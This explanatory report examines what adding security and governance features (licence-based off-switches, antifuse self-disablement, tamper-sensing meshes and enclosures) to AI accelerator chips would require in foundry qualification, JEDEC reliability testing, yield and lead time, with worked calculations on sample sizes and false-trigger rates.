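# Adding security-specific manufacturing steps to AI chips: foundry qualification, yield and lead time

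## How AI chips are made, and what physical governance features would change

A physical governance feature is a part of a chip, its package or its enclosure that makes rules on the chip's use verifiable or enforceable against someone who holds the hardware. The chips are AI accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic that large AI models need in training and use. States or companies that agree to limit what they do with such models need a way to check on each other. Several researchers have proposed building this check into the accelerators, because frontier AI development requires a great many of them and their supply chain is very concentrated. One design stops the chip from computing without a current licence. Others surround the chip with a cover that detects tampering.

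Some of these features consist of ordinary circuits. Others need layers, materials or sealed packages that standard chip manufacturing does not provide. Before a factory can add these to a running production line, it has to show that the resulting chips last for years and that the new step does not ruin too many of them. How much of this work a feature requires depends mostly on the stage of manufacturing where it is added.

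### From design to volume production

Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, divides chip production into three stages: design and mask creation, wafer fabrication, and assembly and testing. A company such as NVIDIA, Google or Amazon usually designs an AI chip, and a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, produces it. TSMC of Taiwan is by far the largest foundry. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing.

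Designers first describe the chip's behaviour in code. Software then turns the code into gates, small circuits of a few transistors that each compute one logical operation, and finally into a layout of transistors and wires. Much of a modern chip consists of ready-made circuits, known as IP blocks, that designers license. The whole design must follow the foundry's process design kit (PDK), the files of design rules, device models and checks for one node. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, such as TSMC's N3 or Intel's 18A. Each node comes with process options, which are extras, such as one-time-programmable memory, that the foundry has already qualified and customers can order.

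Engineers verify a chip's design, largely by simulating it, before they hand over the finished design for mask-making. This handover is called tape-out. A mask is the stencil for one patterning step, and each such step is a mask layer. An error found after tape-out can force a respin, which requires new masks and another manufacturing run. A high-performance chip on a leading node usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that its Jalapeño accelerator had taken nine months, but the only evidence so far is the company's own statement.

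In the factory, each layer of the chip goes through much the same cycle, which Hitachi High-Tech's *Semiconductor manufacturing process* sets out. A machine deposits a thin film on a silicon wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography tool projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and an etching tool cuts the film to that pattern. A finished chip often takes several hundred process steps, as *The CMOS Fabrication Flow* explains. The front end of line makes the transistors, at the bottom; the back end of line then makes the metal wiring above them. (Manufacturers also call the whole of wafer fabrication "front-end processing" and the packaging "back-end processing", as Renesas does. The words "of line" mark the narrower sense.)

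The wafer now holds many copies of the design. A saw cuts it into single pieces of silicon called dies. In the usual process, as TechTarget describes it, an assembly plant mounts each die on a base, adds its external electrical connections, encloses it in a protective package and tests it a last time. AI accelerators need a more elaborate process called advanced packaging, which joins several dies and stacks of memory closely in one package. TSMC's version is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), and Epoch AI describes its use for joining chiplets, small dies made separately, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on one substrate. The main dies in such a package lie face down, with their wiring side on a dense field of tiny solder bumps and the cooler pressing on the silicon at the back.

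Yield is the share of dies or packages that work. Die yield depends heavily on defect density (D0), the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. Defect density is high when a process is new and falls as the factory runs wafers and finds and corrects faults, an improvement the industry calls yield learning. A packaging failure costs more than a die failure because it can ruin a good die and several good memory stacks. Before volume production, the foundry and the chip company also carry out qualification, a set of tests to show that a process or product will last its intended life.

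Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that CoWoS packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. Packaging has much less room for extra work than die production. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A feature that lengthens packaging would therefore slow the step that was already limiting output.

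### Five levels of change

Most of the concrete proposals come from two papers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a lock built from ordinary circuits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys the parts of a larger system called flexHEG. This system has a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks that agreed rules are followed, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from physical interference. The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a lasting trace for an inspector, or tamper-responsive, so that interference triggers a response from the device, such as erasing its keys or disabling the chip.

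Five levels describe how far such features change manufacturing.

| Level | What changes | Proposed features | Manufacturing steps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circuits only | Petrie's off-switch; a guarantee processor as a block on the main die | Design, verification, tape-out, chip test |
| 2 | An option the foundry already sells | Antifuse memory for keys and counters; antifuse arrays that disable the chip | As level 1, plus the memory option and the writing of secrets at test |
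| 3 | A new layer or material on the die | Nanothermite on the chip surface; a sensing mesh in an added metal layer | Wafer fabrication, or a new step between it and dicing; qualification of the process |
| 4 | A new packaging step | A chip-scale enclosure with a conductive mesh; capacitors for destructive discharge | Assembly, package test, cooling, qualification of the package |
| 5 | An enclosure outside the package | A sealed circuit board, server tray or rack | Server assembly and maintenance |

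A single proposal can span several rows. A tamper-responsive accelerator might use a mesh in its package to detect interference, antifuses on the die to destroy itself, and a battery on the board to power both. The accelerator would not be ready until the slowest of these parts was ready.

### Level 1: the embedded off-switch

Petrie's off-switch consists of thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the accelerator. Each block performs a minor but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sorting data packets left and right, and has a counter of permitted operations that starts at zero when the chip powers up. To raise the counter, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a domestic regulator or a group of countries bound by an agreement. The authoriser signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the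 signature against a public key in its circuitry and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the counter. Each operation then subtracts one. At zero the block stops working, which makes the chip's calculations wrong and the chip useless until the next licence arrives. The switch doesn't depend on an "off" signal reaching the chip, which matters for chips in unknown places without an internet connection.

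The cost in silicon is small. Checking the signature takes most of a block's circuitry, roughly 9,000 gates, and at the usual four transistors a gate the block comes to under 40,000 transistors. The rest is multiplication:

- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion (the transistor count of NVIDIA's H100) = 0.5%

The gate count comes from Wenger and Hutter (2011), *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*. Their circuit measured 8,958 gate equivalents in an old 0.13-micrometre process and worked with 163-bit numbers, shorter than the 256 bits now usual for signatures of this type. A stronger block would be larger. Published low-area processors from around 2010 that used 192-bit prime fields took between about 12,000 and 23,000 gates, and at the top of that range the same calculation gives 1.15% of an H100.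 The area argument holds even if Petrie was too optimistic by a factor of two or three. Speed is not an obstacle either, because a block running at one gigahertz would check a signature in under a millisecond. A check needs about two elliptic-curve multiplications, each of which took Wenger and Hutter's processor 285,000 clock cycles.

Petrie concludes that the design is compatible with existing manufacturing processes because its parts are ordinary, and that adding the blocks would be standard procedure because chip designers often use other firms' IP blocks. This is right as far as the foundry is concerned. The main version of the block contains only logic gates, a random number generator built as a ring of gates, and a public key fixed in the pattern of the masks. The foundry would need no new tool, material or process qualification, and would handle the chip like any other customer design.

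The work shifts to the designer, who needs a new tape-out because circuits can't be added to an existing chip. Before that tape-out, someone has to verify ten thousand security blocks inside an already very complex chip. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 qualified participants, found that verification takes up about half of project time and that most projects run late. Only 5% of those who design custom chips reported a chip that was correct at first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024, and Siemens lists security among the reported contributors to respins. The survey covers many kinds of chips, and Siemens does not claim that security features cause the decline. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block passes its separate tests, because the problems arise between blocks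 under real operating conditions. That description fits the off-switch well, since Petrie's design deliberately places its blocks between the chip's other parts.

Petrie concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical design, and that a flaw in them could lock out a legitimate user. He proposes putting blocks where signals have time to spare, and guarding against flaws with the methods designers already use for other IP blocks. By a rough calculation, if every block is essential and no more than 1% of chips may fail over their lives because of a block, each of 10,000 blocks can have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of failing. An 80-billion-transistor chip works with the equivalent of two million such blocks, so ordinary logic is far more reliable than that. The doubtful parts are the ones that ordinary logic lacks, such as the random number generator and the counter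 that must never stick at zero.

A chip whose counters start at zero is locked when the factory tester first powers it. Either the factory obtains licences for every die, including those that will be discarded, or the designer adds a test mode without the locks. That mode must be permanently disabled before the chip ships, usually with a fuse or an antifuse. Most large chips already contain a few of these, so the step is small, but it takes the design to level 2.

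Petrie fixes the public key in the masks so that nobody can misconfigure it later. The authoriser must therefore create its keys before tape-out. He also recommends different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. Each batch with its own key then needs at least one mask of its own.

Other level 1 features are smaller. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose circuits that slow a chip down by degrees, by restricting the size, speed or bandwidth of its on-chip memory. They build the four restrictions from familiar chip design mechanisms, with fewer than about 10,000 added flip-flops (one-bit storage cells). The results come only from simulations, in which cutting a resource on an NVIDIA A100 to one eighth lowered performance by up to 80%. The threat model allows an adversary physical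 access to the chip but assumes that he cannot alter the hardware. For that assumption to hold against an owner with a laboratory, the chip would need some other protection.

NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track its operations and memory traffic, so adapting them for monitoring would add hardly any circuitry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a comparison of monitoring proposals, judges this the least costly option but also the weakest against a determined adversary, because the counters were designed for debugging and not to resist tampering. It also cites a rating that puts on-chip mechanisms in general at "low technological readiness" because they lack working prototypes.

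### Level 2: antifuses

An antifuse is a memory element that starts disconnected and becomes permanently connected when a high voltage is applied. Foundries and their partners sell antifuse memory as a process option, and two groups of governance features depend on it.

The first is stored secrets. Petrie wants several kinds of security block on each chip, so that one broken assumption does not defeat them all, and the variants beyond his main design rely on permanent storage. One replaces the random number generator with a counter that numbers the licences, and burns an antifuse bit for each, or about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Another replaces public-key cryptography, which quantum computers may one day break, with a 256-bit secret key and a standard cipher, AES. The area he gives for the AES circuit, 20 square micrometres at 40 nanometres, looks like a misprint, because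 it fits only a few dozen gates and AES takes thousands. Even at the correct size, the circuit would take up a small share of the die. A third variant uses no cryptography, only a list of 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. He also mentions physical unclonable functions as a substitute. These are circuits that derive a secret from accidental variations in an individual piece of silicon.

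So standard components suffice for the main block, but they suffice for the package of variants that Petrie recommends only if the foundry offers antifuses on the chosen node. The package also needs many antifuses. If 1,000 blocks each carry the 10,000-bit list, the chip needs ten million bits spread over its whole surface. Vendors normally sell antifuse memory as compact arrays with shared programming circuits, so the designer would have to either route secrets from a few central arrays to remote blocks, which weakens the point of having independent blocks, or ask for many small arrays, which waste area on overhead. The test floor would also have to write different secrets into every chip and give the list to the authoriser, and Petrie's scheme requires a trusted facility for that.

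The second use is self-destruction. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing thousands or millions of antifuse bits throughout the accelerator, in a design that works only while they are in the right state. If sensors detect tampering, the chip burns them all and never runs again. They consider this highly effective but unsuitable for existing chips, because it has to be part of the design from the start. The foundry could still mostly use standard components from its catalogue. Burning antifuses takes a raised voltage, and the owner may have disconnected the power by then, so the chip needs a reserve from a battery or a capacitor outside the die. A factory can test the self-destruct mechanism only on chips it is willing to lose, so it has to infer from samples that the mechanism in the other chips will fire when it should and not fire by mistake over years of use. The other disablement options have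 the same testing problem.

### Level 3: new layers and materials on the die

Nanothermite is a reactive material that releases intense heat after a small electrical pulse. Petrie and Aarne call its use on the chip surface experimental. The heat would destroy critical components in response to a tamper signal. An earlier memo by proponents of the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), also lists nanothermite as a way for a device to disable itself permanently.

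No foundry has a standard process for adding an energetic material to a chip. It would first have to decide which surface the material goes on. The wiring side of an accelerator die is covered in solder bumps, which would compete with the material for space. The back is free, but all the chip's heat leaves that way, and the transistors are on the far side of the silicon. Foundries also restrict which metals may enter their tools, because traces from one customer's wafers can ruin another's transistors, so the coating would probably have to be applied on a separate line after the wafer is complete. The material would then have to survive soldering at around 250 °C, and years next to a hot chip, without igniting. An accidental ignition would destroy an entire accelerator and perhaps damage the ones beside it. Everyone who dices, packages or ships the chips would also have to handle the material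 safely, and packaging plants have no routine for this.

The 2024 flexHEG memo adds a fail-safe in which the circuit that prevents ignition needs power, so a chip that loses power destroys itself. This closes a gap in protection during storage and transport, but it also means that a flat battery destroys the accelerator.

A mesh of fine wires that senses interference would be a less radical addition to the die. If the designer can draw it in a metal layer the node already has, it remains a level 1 feature and uses only wiring space. If it needs an extra layer, the foundry has to add masks and process steps to a sequence it has tuned for years, and qualify the result.

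### Level 4: new packaging steps

Petrie and Aarne's secure enclosure can be as small as a single chip. One form uses active sensing: a conductor winds through the enclosure wall, and a circuit measures its capacitance or resistance, which changes if the conductor is damaged. In the other form, the enclosure is a physical unclonable function. The device's secret key is derived from the enclosure's electrical properties, so damage corrupts the key. This form needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensing responds in closer to a millisecond. A packaging house would have to apply the mesh to each unit, connect it to its sensing circuit, test it and, for the key-bearing form, take a first reading. Packaging houses already do each of these steps in some form, but the heat of an AI accelerator makes doing them on top of one new.

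NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so an enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler must be, in Petrie and Aarne's words, "very thin and very thermally conductive". If the heat leaves evenly through 16 square centimetres of silicon, about two dies of the largest size that lithography tools can print, the heat flow is 75 watts per square centimetre. The temperature difference across a layer equals this heat flow times the layer's thickness, divided by its thermal conductivity. For a plastic film 50 micrometres thick with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre and kelvin, typical of the flexible films that carry printed wiring, the difference is nearly 190 °C, and the chip would overheat. A filled material that conducts 25 times better reduces it to about 7.5 °C, which is tolerable but not welcome. The mesh therefore has to be designed as part of the cooling system, not just taken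 from another product's security cover, and every change to it means revisiting the thermal design.

The capacitors are easier. They would charge during normal operation and, on a tamper signal, discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage that would destroy them. Petrie and Aarne note that this needs no change to the main die and only fairly simple additions around it, which makes it a good choice for retrofitting. Packaging houses already fit many chips with small capacitors to steady the power supply. The new elements would be the amount of stored energy and the switch that holds it back, and a single failure of that switch would destroy the product. If the capacitors were mounted on the circuit board instead, the packaging house would not need to change anything.

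A guarantee processor could also go into the package as a separate chiplet. This would hardly add a new step, because the packaging house would place one more die using the same method as for the others. Space is the constraint, because the memory stacks occupy the area next to the accelerator die, and Petrie and Aarne point out that the layout there affects memory latency. They also consider putting the processor inside the memory stack, which would require a memory manufacturer's cooperation as well.

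Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulation and 20% with high-level backing. The full cost of lost packages counts toward these limits, so a new step that spoils one finished accelerator in a hundred would use up at least half of the typical allowance, before the cost of the mesh.

### Level 5: enclosures outside the package

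At this level, the enclosure surrounds a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or, at the extreme, a whole data centre. The server assembler and the operator have to change their routines, but the chip factory does not. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, because they are less closely fitted to any particular accelerator. A box that keeps to standard rack dimensions could serve several generations of chip. A tamper-evident box is simpler still, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a means of destruction, and it can use the kinds of seals and cameras that inspectors use on nuclear material.

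Larger enclosures are harder to maintain. The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely one is to break, and an enclosure that technicians open every month provides little protection. One option is to include spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place. This suits NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, whose accelerators connect through a hub, better than the grid in which Google links its accelerators, where a single dead device disrupts routing for its neighbours. A large enclosure also has more surface where mistakes can be made, and one breach exposes every accelerator inside.

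Cooling is a problem here too, but an easier one, because the boundary no longer has to lie against the silicon. Air can pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight line of sight. Liquid can circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and release its heat through an exchanger at the wall. Mechanical engineers can develop these designs in a workshop, without requalifying a wafer process if the first attempt fails.

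Petrie and Aarne would pair such an enclosure with a guarantee processor in the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster and carries data between servers. Operators can already swap in another manufacturer's controller. The circuits would still have to be designed, verified and taped out, but for a different, simpler chip, and without the accelerator maker's masks. However, a separate component is easier to detach from the accelerator than a block on the same die, so this design relies much more on the enclosure.

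## What standards and foundry documents require before a new step can be sold

Suppose an accelerator designer wants a mesh of fine wires in an extra metal layer on top of the die, so that a circuit underneath can detect anyone drilling through the mesh. The node is already in production, and other customers' chips depend on it. The foundry has machines that deposit and pattern metal, so it can easily make the layer once. Before selling the layer, it has to give designers rules and models for it, and show that the layer lasts and does not harm the transistors and wiring beneath.

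### From feasibility lots to risk production

Work begins with feasibility lots, which are batches of wafers, often 25, that move through the factory together. Engineers usually start with a short loop, in which the wafers go through only the steps under study and carry no transistors. NY CREATES, a public research centre in New York State, can start more than 10,000 full-flow wafers or more than 40,000 short-loop wafers a year, according to its *Infrastructure and Capabilities*, so a short-loop wafer uses roughly a quarter as much capacity as a full-flow one. Engineers can use short-loop wafers to check that the mesh prints without breaks and sticks to the layer below, but they need full-flow wafers to see how it affects transistors.

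Next the foundry needs numbers that designers can use. Shauly (2025), in *Introduction to Qualification Plan*, describes this stage from inside Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry. Engineers measure test structures under a matrix of stress conditions, extract parameters, build a formal reliability model and update the reliability calculator for the technology. The mesh also needs an electrical model, because capacitance between its wires and the metal below slows signals in that metal, and the design software has to account for this.

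The measurements also determine the design rules, such as the minimum spacing between two wires. Engineers check a rule by testing structures that violate it. One of Shauly's plots shows the breakdown voltage of structures with spacings from about 70% to 115% of the permitted minimum. If structures fail only at spacings well below the minimum, the rule has a margin.

The foundry then puts the models and rules into its process design kit. Foundries number the versions of a kit by their own criteria, but the usual pattern is this:

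| PDK version | What it rests on | What a designer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Targets, simulations and the first lots | Estimate area, speed and power, and decide whether to use the process |
| 0.5 | Measurements from an unfinished process | Tape out test chips and start on IP blocks |
| 0.9 | A nearly final process with mostly frozen rules | Design the product; the first customers may tape out |
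| 1.0 | A frozen process, with models that match several lots | Tape out for volume production |

In this example, the node's main kit is already at version 1.0, and the mesh would come as an add-on with its own version number. A designer who started designing the accelerator with version 0.5 of the add-on might have to redraw the mesh and retime the wires under it each time the foundry changed a rule.

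A mature process can still have an immature design kit. SkyWater, an American foundry, has made many commercial designs on its 130-nanometre process. But when it released an open version of the kit with Google, SkyWater's *Versioning Information* called it an experimental preview, probably usable for test chips but not meant for production. The partners were still checking the data against silicon.

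Test chips often travel on a shuttle, a run in which several customers share masks and wafers to split the cost. This can be very cheap at SkyWater's 130 nanometres. SkyWater's *SKY's the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK* mentions students who make a design for $50. An extra layer makes sharing harder because, even if the mask leaves another customer's die blank, that die still goes through the same deposition, heating and etching. The foundry therefore needs other customers who accept this, or a separate run for the mesh.

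After the test chips, the foundry makes qualification lots with the intended production process and stresses them until it can show an adequate lifetime. Many customers choose risk production, in which the foundry starts saleable wafers before qualification is complete and the customer accepts that they may have to be scrapped if a problem emerges later.

X-FAB, a foundry for analog chips and sensors, has qualified a thick insulating layer that separates high-voltage circuits from low-voltage ones. It built one test chip with 11 micrometres of insulation, which withstood 6,000 volts, the limit of the test equipment, and another with 14 micrometres. Customers can now download design kits, request samples and obtain full process qualification reports. The designer of the mesh would need the same documents.

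### Who pays and who signs off

The foundry is responsible for most of this work. According to *Introduction to Environmental Reliability (Product Qualification)* (Shauly, 2025), the foundry must qualify the transistors and wiring, design the test chip, correct any faults and record the results in a technology qualification report. The foundry, the customer or an outside laboratory may test the chip. A customer driving the development may define part or all of the test chip. Shauly adds that in many cases the foundry itself sets the final pass criteria, after considering the application and the typical chip size.

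The foundry and its customers settle by contract who pays for a new step. A foundry usually pays for a step that it expects many customers to order, and recovers the cost through wafer prices. If only one customer wants the step, the foundry will usually expect that customer to pay for the engineering lots, masks and tests, and perhaps to commit to a volume of orders. A tamper mesh would probably be treated as a single-customer step at first, since few chip buyers would choose it for their own benefit. Governments that want the mesh may have to pay for it or require it.

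The chip company then qualifies its own product, and its customers decide whether to accept it. All of these tests concern chips that fail without being attacked, and nobody involved certifies that the mesh would stop an attacker. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to arrange a separate security evaluation.

### The JEDEC documents

Most foundries and chip companies take their tests from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. Its documents are voluntary, but customers often write them into contracts.

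JEDEC's *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines (Wafer Fabrication Manufacturing Sites)* (2014), known as JEP001, covers the manufacturing process itself and describes two stages of qualification. In Level 1, the foundry looks for weaknesses by wearing out specially designed test structures. In Level 2, it runs life tests on a technology qualification vehicle, a working chip that stands in for future products. (These levels are unrelated to the five levels of manufacturing change.) JEDEC has since divided the guidelines into separate parts for wiring, transistors and the qualification vehicle. The part on the qualification vehicle is now JEDEC's *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2024).

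JEP001 contains no pass or fail values and recommends no particular test structures, so a foundry that wants to qualify a tamper mesh would have to design suitable structures and agree the limits with its customer. The usual test vehicle, a large block of SRAM (ordinary on-chip memory) with 512 megabits at the 16-nanometre node, would not help much. Shauly calls SRAM the best vehicle for studying defect density but warns that its uniform layout cannot reveal problems in other layouts, and a mesh across the whole die is laid out very differently from a memory cell.

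A companion standard for finished products, JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), or JESD47, gives the numbers. In its main life test, 77 chips from each of three nonconsecutive lots run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more and at the maximum supply voltage, and none may fail. JEDEC issued a newer edition, *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025), that August. The sample of 77 per lot was already traditional when JEDEC rewrote the standard after 2004, and Shauly still called three lots of 77 typical in March 2025.

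Packaged chips undergo further tests, usually on 25 units from each of three lots. They spend 1,000 hours in storage at 150 °C and another 1,000 hours under voltage at 85 °C and 85% humidity, or a shorter and hotter equivalent. Nanothermite on the die would have to go through the storage test without igniting or losing its ability to ignite.

Temperature cycling is a less demanding test. One of JEDEC's options is 2,300 cycles between 0 and 100 °C. Damage to solder joints grows with the square of the temperature swing, so this is equivalent to 2,300 × (100 ÷ 40)² = 14,375 swings of 40 °C. JEDEC's profile for a server has 44 such swings in 11 years, and an accelerator that heated and cooled once a day would go through about 4,000. This margin is calculated for solder, so the supplier of a new mesh material would have to measure how that material fatigues.

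JEDEC also lists the changes that typically require a supplier to qualify a chip again. Every governance feature inside the package appears there under some heading:

| Feature | Matching change on JEDEC's list |
|---|---|
| Off-switch circuits | Addition of a major circuit block |
| Antifuse memory | Addition of an embedded memory block |
| Mesh in an added metal layer | Frontside metal, vias, insulating materials, passivation |
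| Nanothermite on the die | Die coating or wafer backside operation |
| Mesh in the package | Encapsulation, new combination of chip and package |
| Enclosure outside the package | None: the standard covers only free-standing components |

The amount of testing required varies widely between the rows. A new or redesigned product within an already qualified family may need tests on only one lot, and a minor change to the logic may need only a functional check. The one-lot rule would help Petrie's off-switch, whose circuits use the foundry's ordinary transistors, but not a new material, which belongs to no qualified family.

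JEDEC advises suppliers not to apply the standard's listed conditions where they know or suspect a new failure mechanism, a limit that matters greatly for the more exotic features. Suppliers should first use two other JEDEC methods to learn how the mechanism responds to stress, then design a test for it. For nanothermite, this is a research project, and no standard can specify how long it will take.

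Once a chip is on the market, its maker must also warn customers of changes. JEDEC's *Customer Notification of Product/Process Changes by Solid-State Suppliers* (JESD46, 2011) governed these notices until July 2016. The current version of its successor, J-STD-046, is JEDEC's *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025). According to Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)*, customers are notified of major changes that affect a product's form, fit or function, or that harm its quality or reliability. Altera's *Quality Policies* set a minimum notice of 90 days, and NXP's *Change Management and Customer Communication* treats a change as accepted if the customer does not acknowledge the notice within 30 days.

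Even small changes can trigger this procedure. In January 2022 the chipmaker onsemi announced that it was thickening a chip's top metal layer from 1.5 to 2 micrometres and changing the bond wire and moulding compound (*Final Product/Process Change Notification*, 2022). Although the datasheet stayed the same, onsemi had repeated the reliability qualification and measured the chip's electrical behaviour over temperature. A foundry can spare most customers this work by making the mesh optional. If it changed the standard process instead, every chip company on the node would have to consider whether to retest its products and notify its buyers.

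### Why an added layer reopens old tests

JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), or JEP122, lists the mechanisms by which chips wear out and the formulas for them. For each mechanism, engineers want to know the activation energy, which measures, in electronvolts (eV), how strongly heat speeds it up.

Two of the main mechanisms damage the wiring. In electromigration, flowing electrons push metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens or the displaced metal touches a neighbouring wire. *Electromigration, TDDB and NBTI/PBTI* gives an activation energy of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 eV for copper. In stress migration, mechanical tension in the metal moves atoms, and gaps can form even when no current flows.

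Insulators and transistors age too. In time-dependent dielectric breakdown, an insulating film under constant voltage can suddenly conduct after years, even though the voltage is far below the level that would break it immediately. In hot carrier injection, fast electrons get trapped in the gate insulator, the thin film that separates a transistor's control electrode, or gate, from its channel. Bias temperature instability comes from holding a voltage on the gate, mostly at high temperature. These last two effects shift the voltage at which the transistor switches, slowing the chip until it is too slow to meet its timing requirements.

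A layer added at the top of the die can affect all of these. Depositing it heats the finished wafer, and copper wiring with its fragile insulators tolerates only about 400 °C. Even below that temperature, repeated heating can open gaps in the copper or release hydrogen, which alters the bonds at the gate insulator and so changes how the transistor ages. Etching the layer in a plasma also leaves electric charge on the metal. A mesh that spans the die is a very large antenna for this charge, which can damage the sensing circuit's gate insulator by escaping through it.

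The film also pulls on the wafer. Shauly shows a case in which the passivation, the protective glass over a chip, cracked during temperature cycling because wide metal plates and the material around them expanded by different amounts. The chips still passed their electrical test, although moisture could later have entered through the cracks and corroded the metal. Designers of a tamper shield would be tempted to use such plates. To find such cracks, the foundry would have to cut samples open and examine them under an electron microscope, or dip wafers in acid, which seeps through fine cracks and etches the material below.

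The third danger is contamination, which is why foundries restrict which metals may enter their tools. The foundry has to show that the new material does not spread within the chip or contaminate machines that also process other wafers.

A foundry doesn't have to repeat every qualification test, however. Shauly considers a process with ten metal layers that the foundry extends to twelve, with the new layers copying existing ones. He would not repeat the electromigration tests, but he would go through the possible failures one by one to rule out wafer bow, plasma damage and stress migration. A mesh drawn in a copy of an existing metal layer would fall into this lighter category, but not one made in a new metal or at a thickness the foundry has never used. JEDEC also asks suppliers to assess how a change interacts with the unchanged parts of the chip and package.

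### What 231 surviving chips prove

The sample rule in JESD47 follows from a short calculation. If a fraction *p* of all chips would fail the test, the chance that 231 randomly chosen chips (3 × 77) all survive is about e^(−231*p*). To be 90% confident that *p* is below some limit, one looks for the value at which a clean result would have only a 10% chance:

- e^(−231*p*) = 0.1
- *p* = 2.303 ÷ 231 = 0.997%

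A test with no failures therefore shows, with 90% confidence, that at most 1% of chips would fail it, as JEDEC states. The same formula gives the figure in a NASA (2023) presentation on a military standard, which calls for 45 parts to show that less than about 5% are defective. JEDEC allows a third of the sample for a single unique and expensive component. An accelerator might qualify for this smaller sample, but 77 chips passing without a failure would show only that at most 3% would fail.

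To translate the oven into years of use, engineers apply the Arrhenius formula, which describes how heat speeds up many chemical and physical processes. The acceleration factor is e raised to the power (*E* ÷ *k*) × (1 ÷ *T*use − 1 ÷ *T*stress). *E* is the activation energy, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 eV per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. At 0.7 eV and a test temperature of 125 °C (398 K):

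- for use at 55 °C (328 K): 8,123 × 0.000536 = 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 78
- for use at 85 °C (358 K): 8,123 × 0.000281 = 2.28, and e^2.28 is about 10

In the standard test, 1,000 hours in the oven correspond to about nine years of use at 55 °C, but only a little more than one year at 85 °C. The test therefore provides rather little evidence about the later life of a chip that runs hot. A lower activation energy further reduces the equivalent time in use. JEDEC notes that at 0.4 eV the acceleration factor for 55 °C falls to about 12, or 1.4 years.

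JEDEC recommends filling this gap with wafer-level tests, which use higher voltages and currents to cause failures through individual mechanisms. Foundries already have such data for their standard layers but would have to produce it for the mesh. Shauly gives 100,000 hours (11.4 years) as a typical lifetime criterion for consumer products, though many chip companies accept seven years or even five.

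The test takes only six weeks, but three separate lots have to be made first. A chip failure caused by the new layer adds further delay, because engineers have to find the cause, correct the process and show that the correction works, which may mean waiting for new wafers.

### The stricter rules for cars

Carmakers use a stricter standard, AEC-Q100, from the Automotive Electronics Council. A workshop presentation at NASA gives its goal as zero defects. The standard divides chips into grades 0 to 3 by temperature range and requires the supplier to provide the stress data and a certificate of design and construction. Shauly puts the minimum for automotive qualification at three lots of 800 units without a failure, and says that more than 5,000 units is typical. By the formula for the sample rule, if all 2,400 units pass, at most 0.1% of chips would fail, which is a tenth of JEDEC's limit.

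Process changes are also harder for automotive chips. If a broad change combines, for example, a new site with new materials, the supplier can choose worst-case test chips that cover all the possible combinations. Analog Devices quotes this rule from AEC-Q100, the automotive qualification standard for chips, in a test matrix it used for a change notice. NXP describes a further procedure, in which carmakers and their suppliers approve a part's design and production process.

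Passing the tests may still not be enough. According to ASM International, participants at a workshop on automotive electronics agreed that standard components alone often cannot deliver zero defects and more than 15 years of life. They suggested adding redundancy, external protection and better cooling. An ordinary accelerator doesn't need AEC-Q100, because a data centre is a much gentler environment than an engine compartment. But a feature that can destroy the accelerator must, like an airbag, trigger when it is needed and at no other time, so the automotive sample is a more sensible starting point for it.

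### How often a self-disabling chip might fire by mistake

A false trigger occurs when a chip disables itself although nobody has tampered with it. Suppose 231 chips with this feature pass the life test with no false triggers. Together they accumulate 231,000 device-hours in the oven, which the acceleration factor converts into hours of normal use. If the rate of false triggers is constant over time, its upper bound at 60% confidence, the level JEDEC uses for early failures, is 0.916 divided by the hours of normal use. At 90% confidence, the numerator is 2.303.

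| Assumption | Acceleration factor | False triggers a year per million chips, at most (60% confidence) | The same at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV, use at 55 °C | 78 | 450 | 1,100 |
| 0.7 eV, use at 85 °C | 10 | 3,600 | 8,900 |
| 0.4 eV, use at 85 °C | 3.7 | 9,500 | 24,000 |
| No effect of temperature | 1 | 35,000 | 87,000 |

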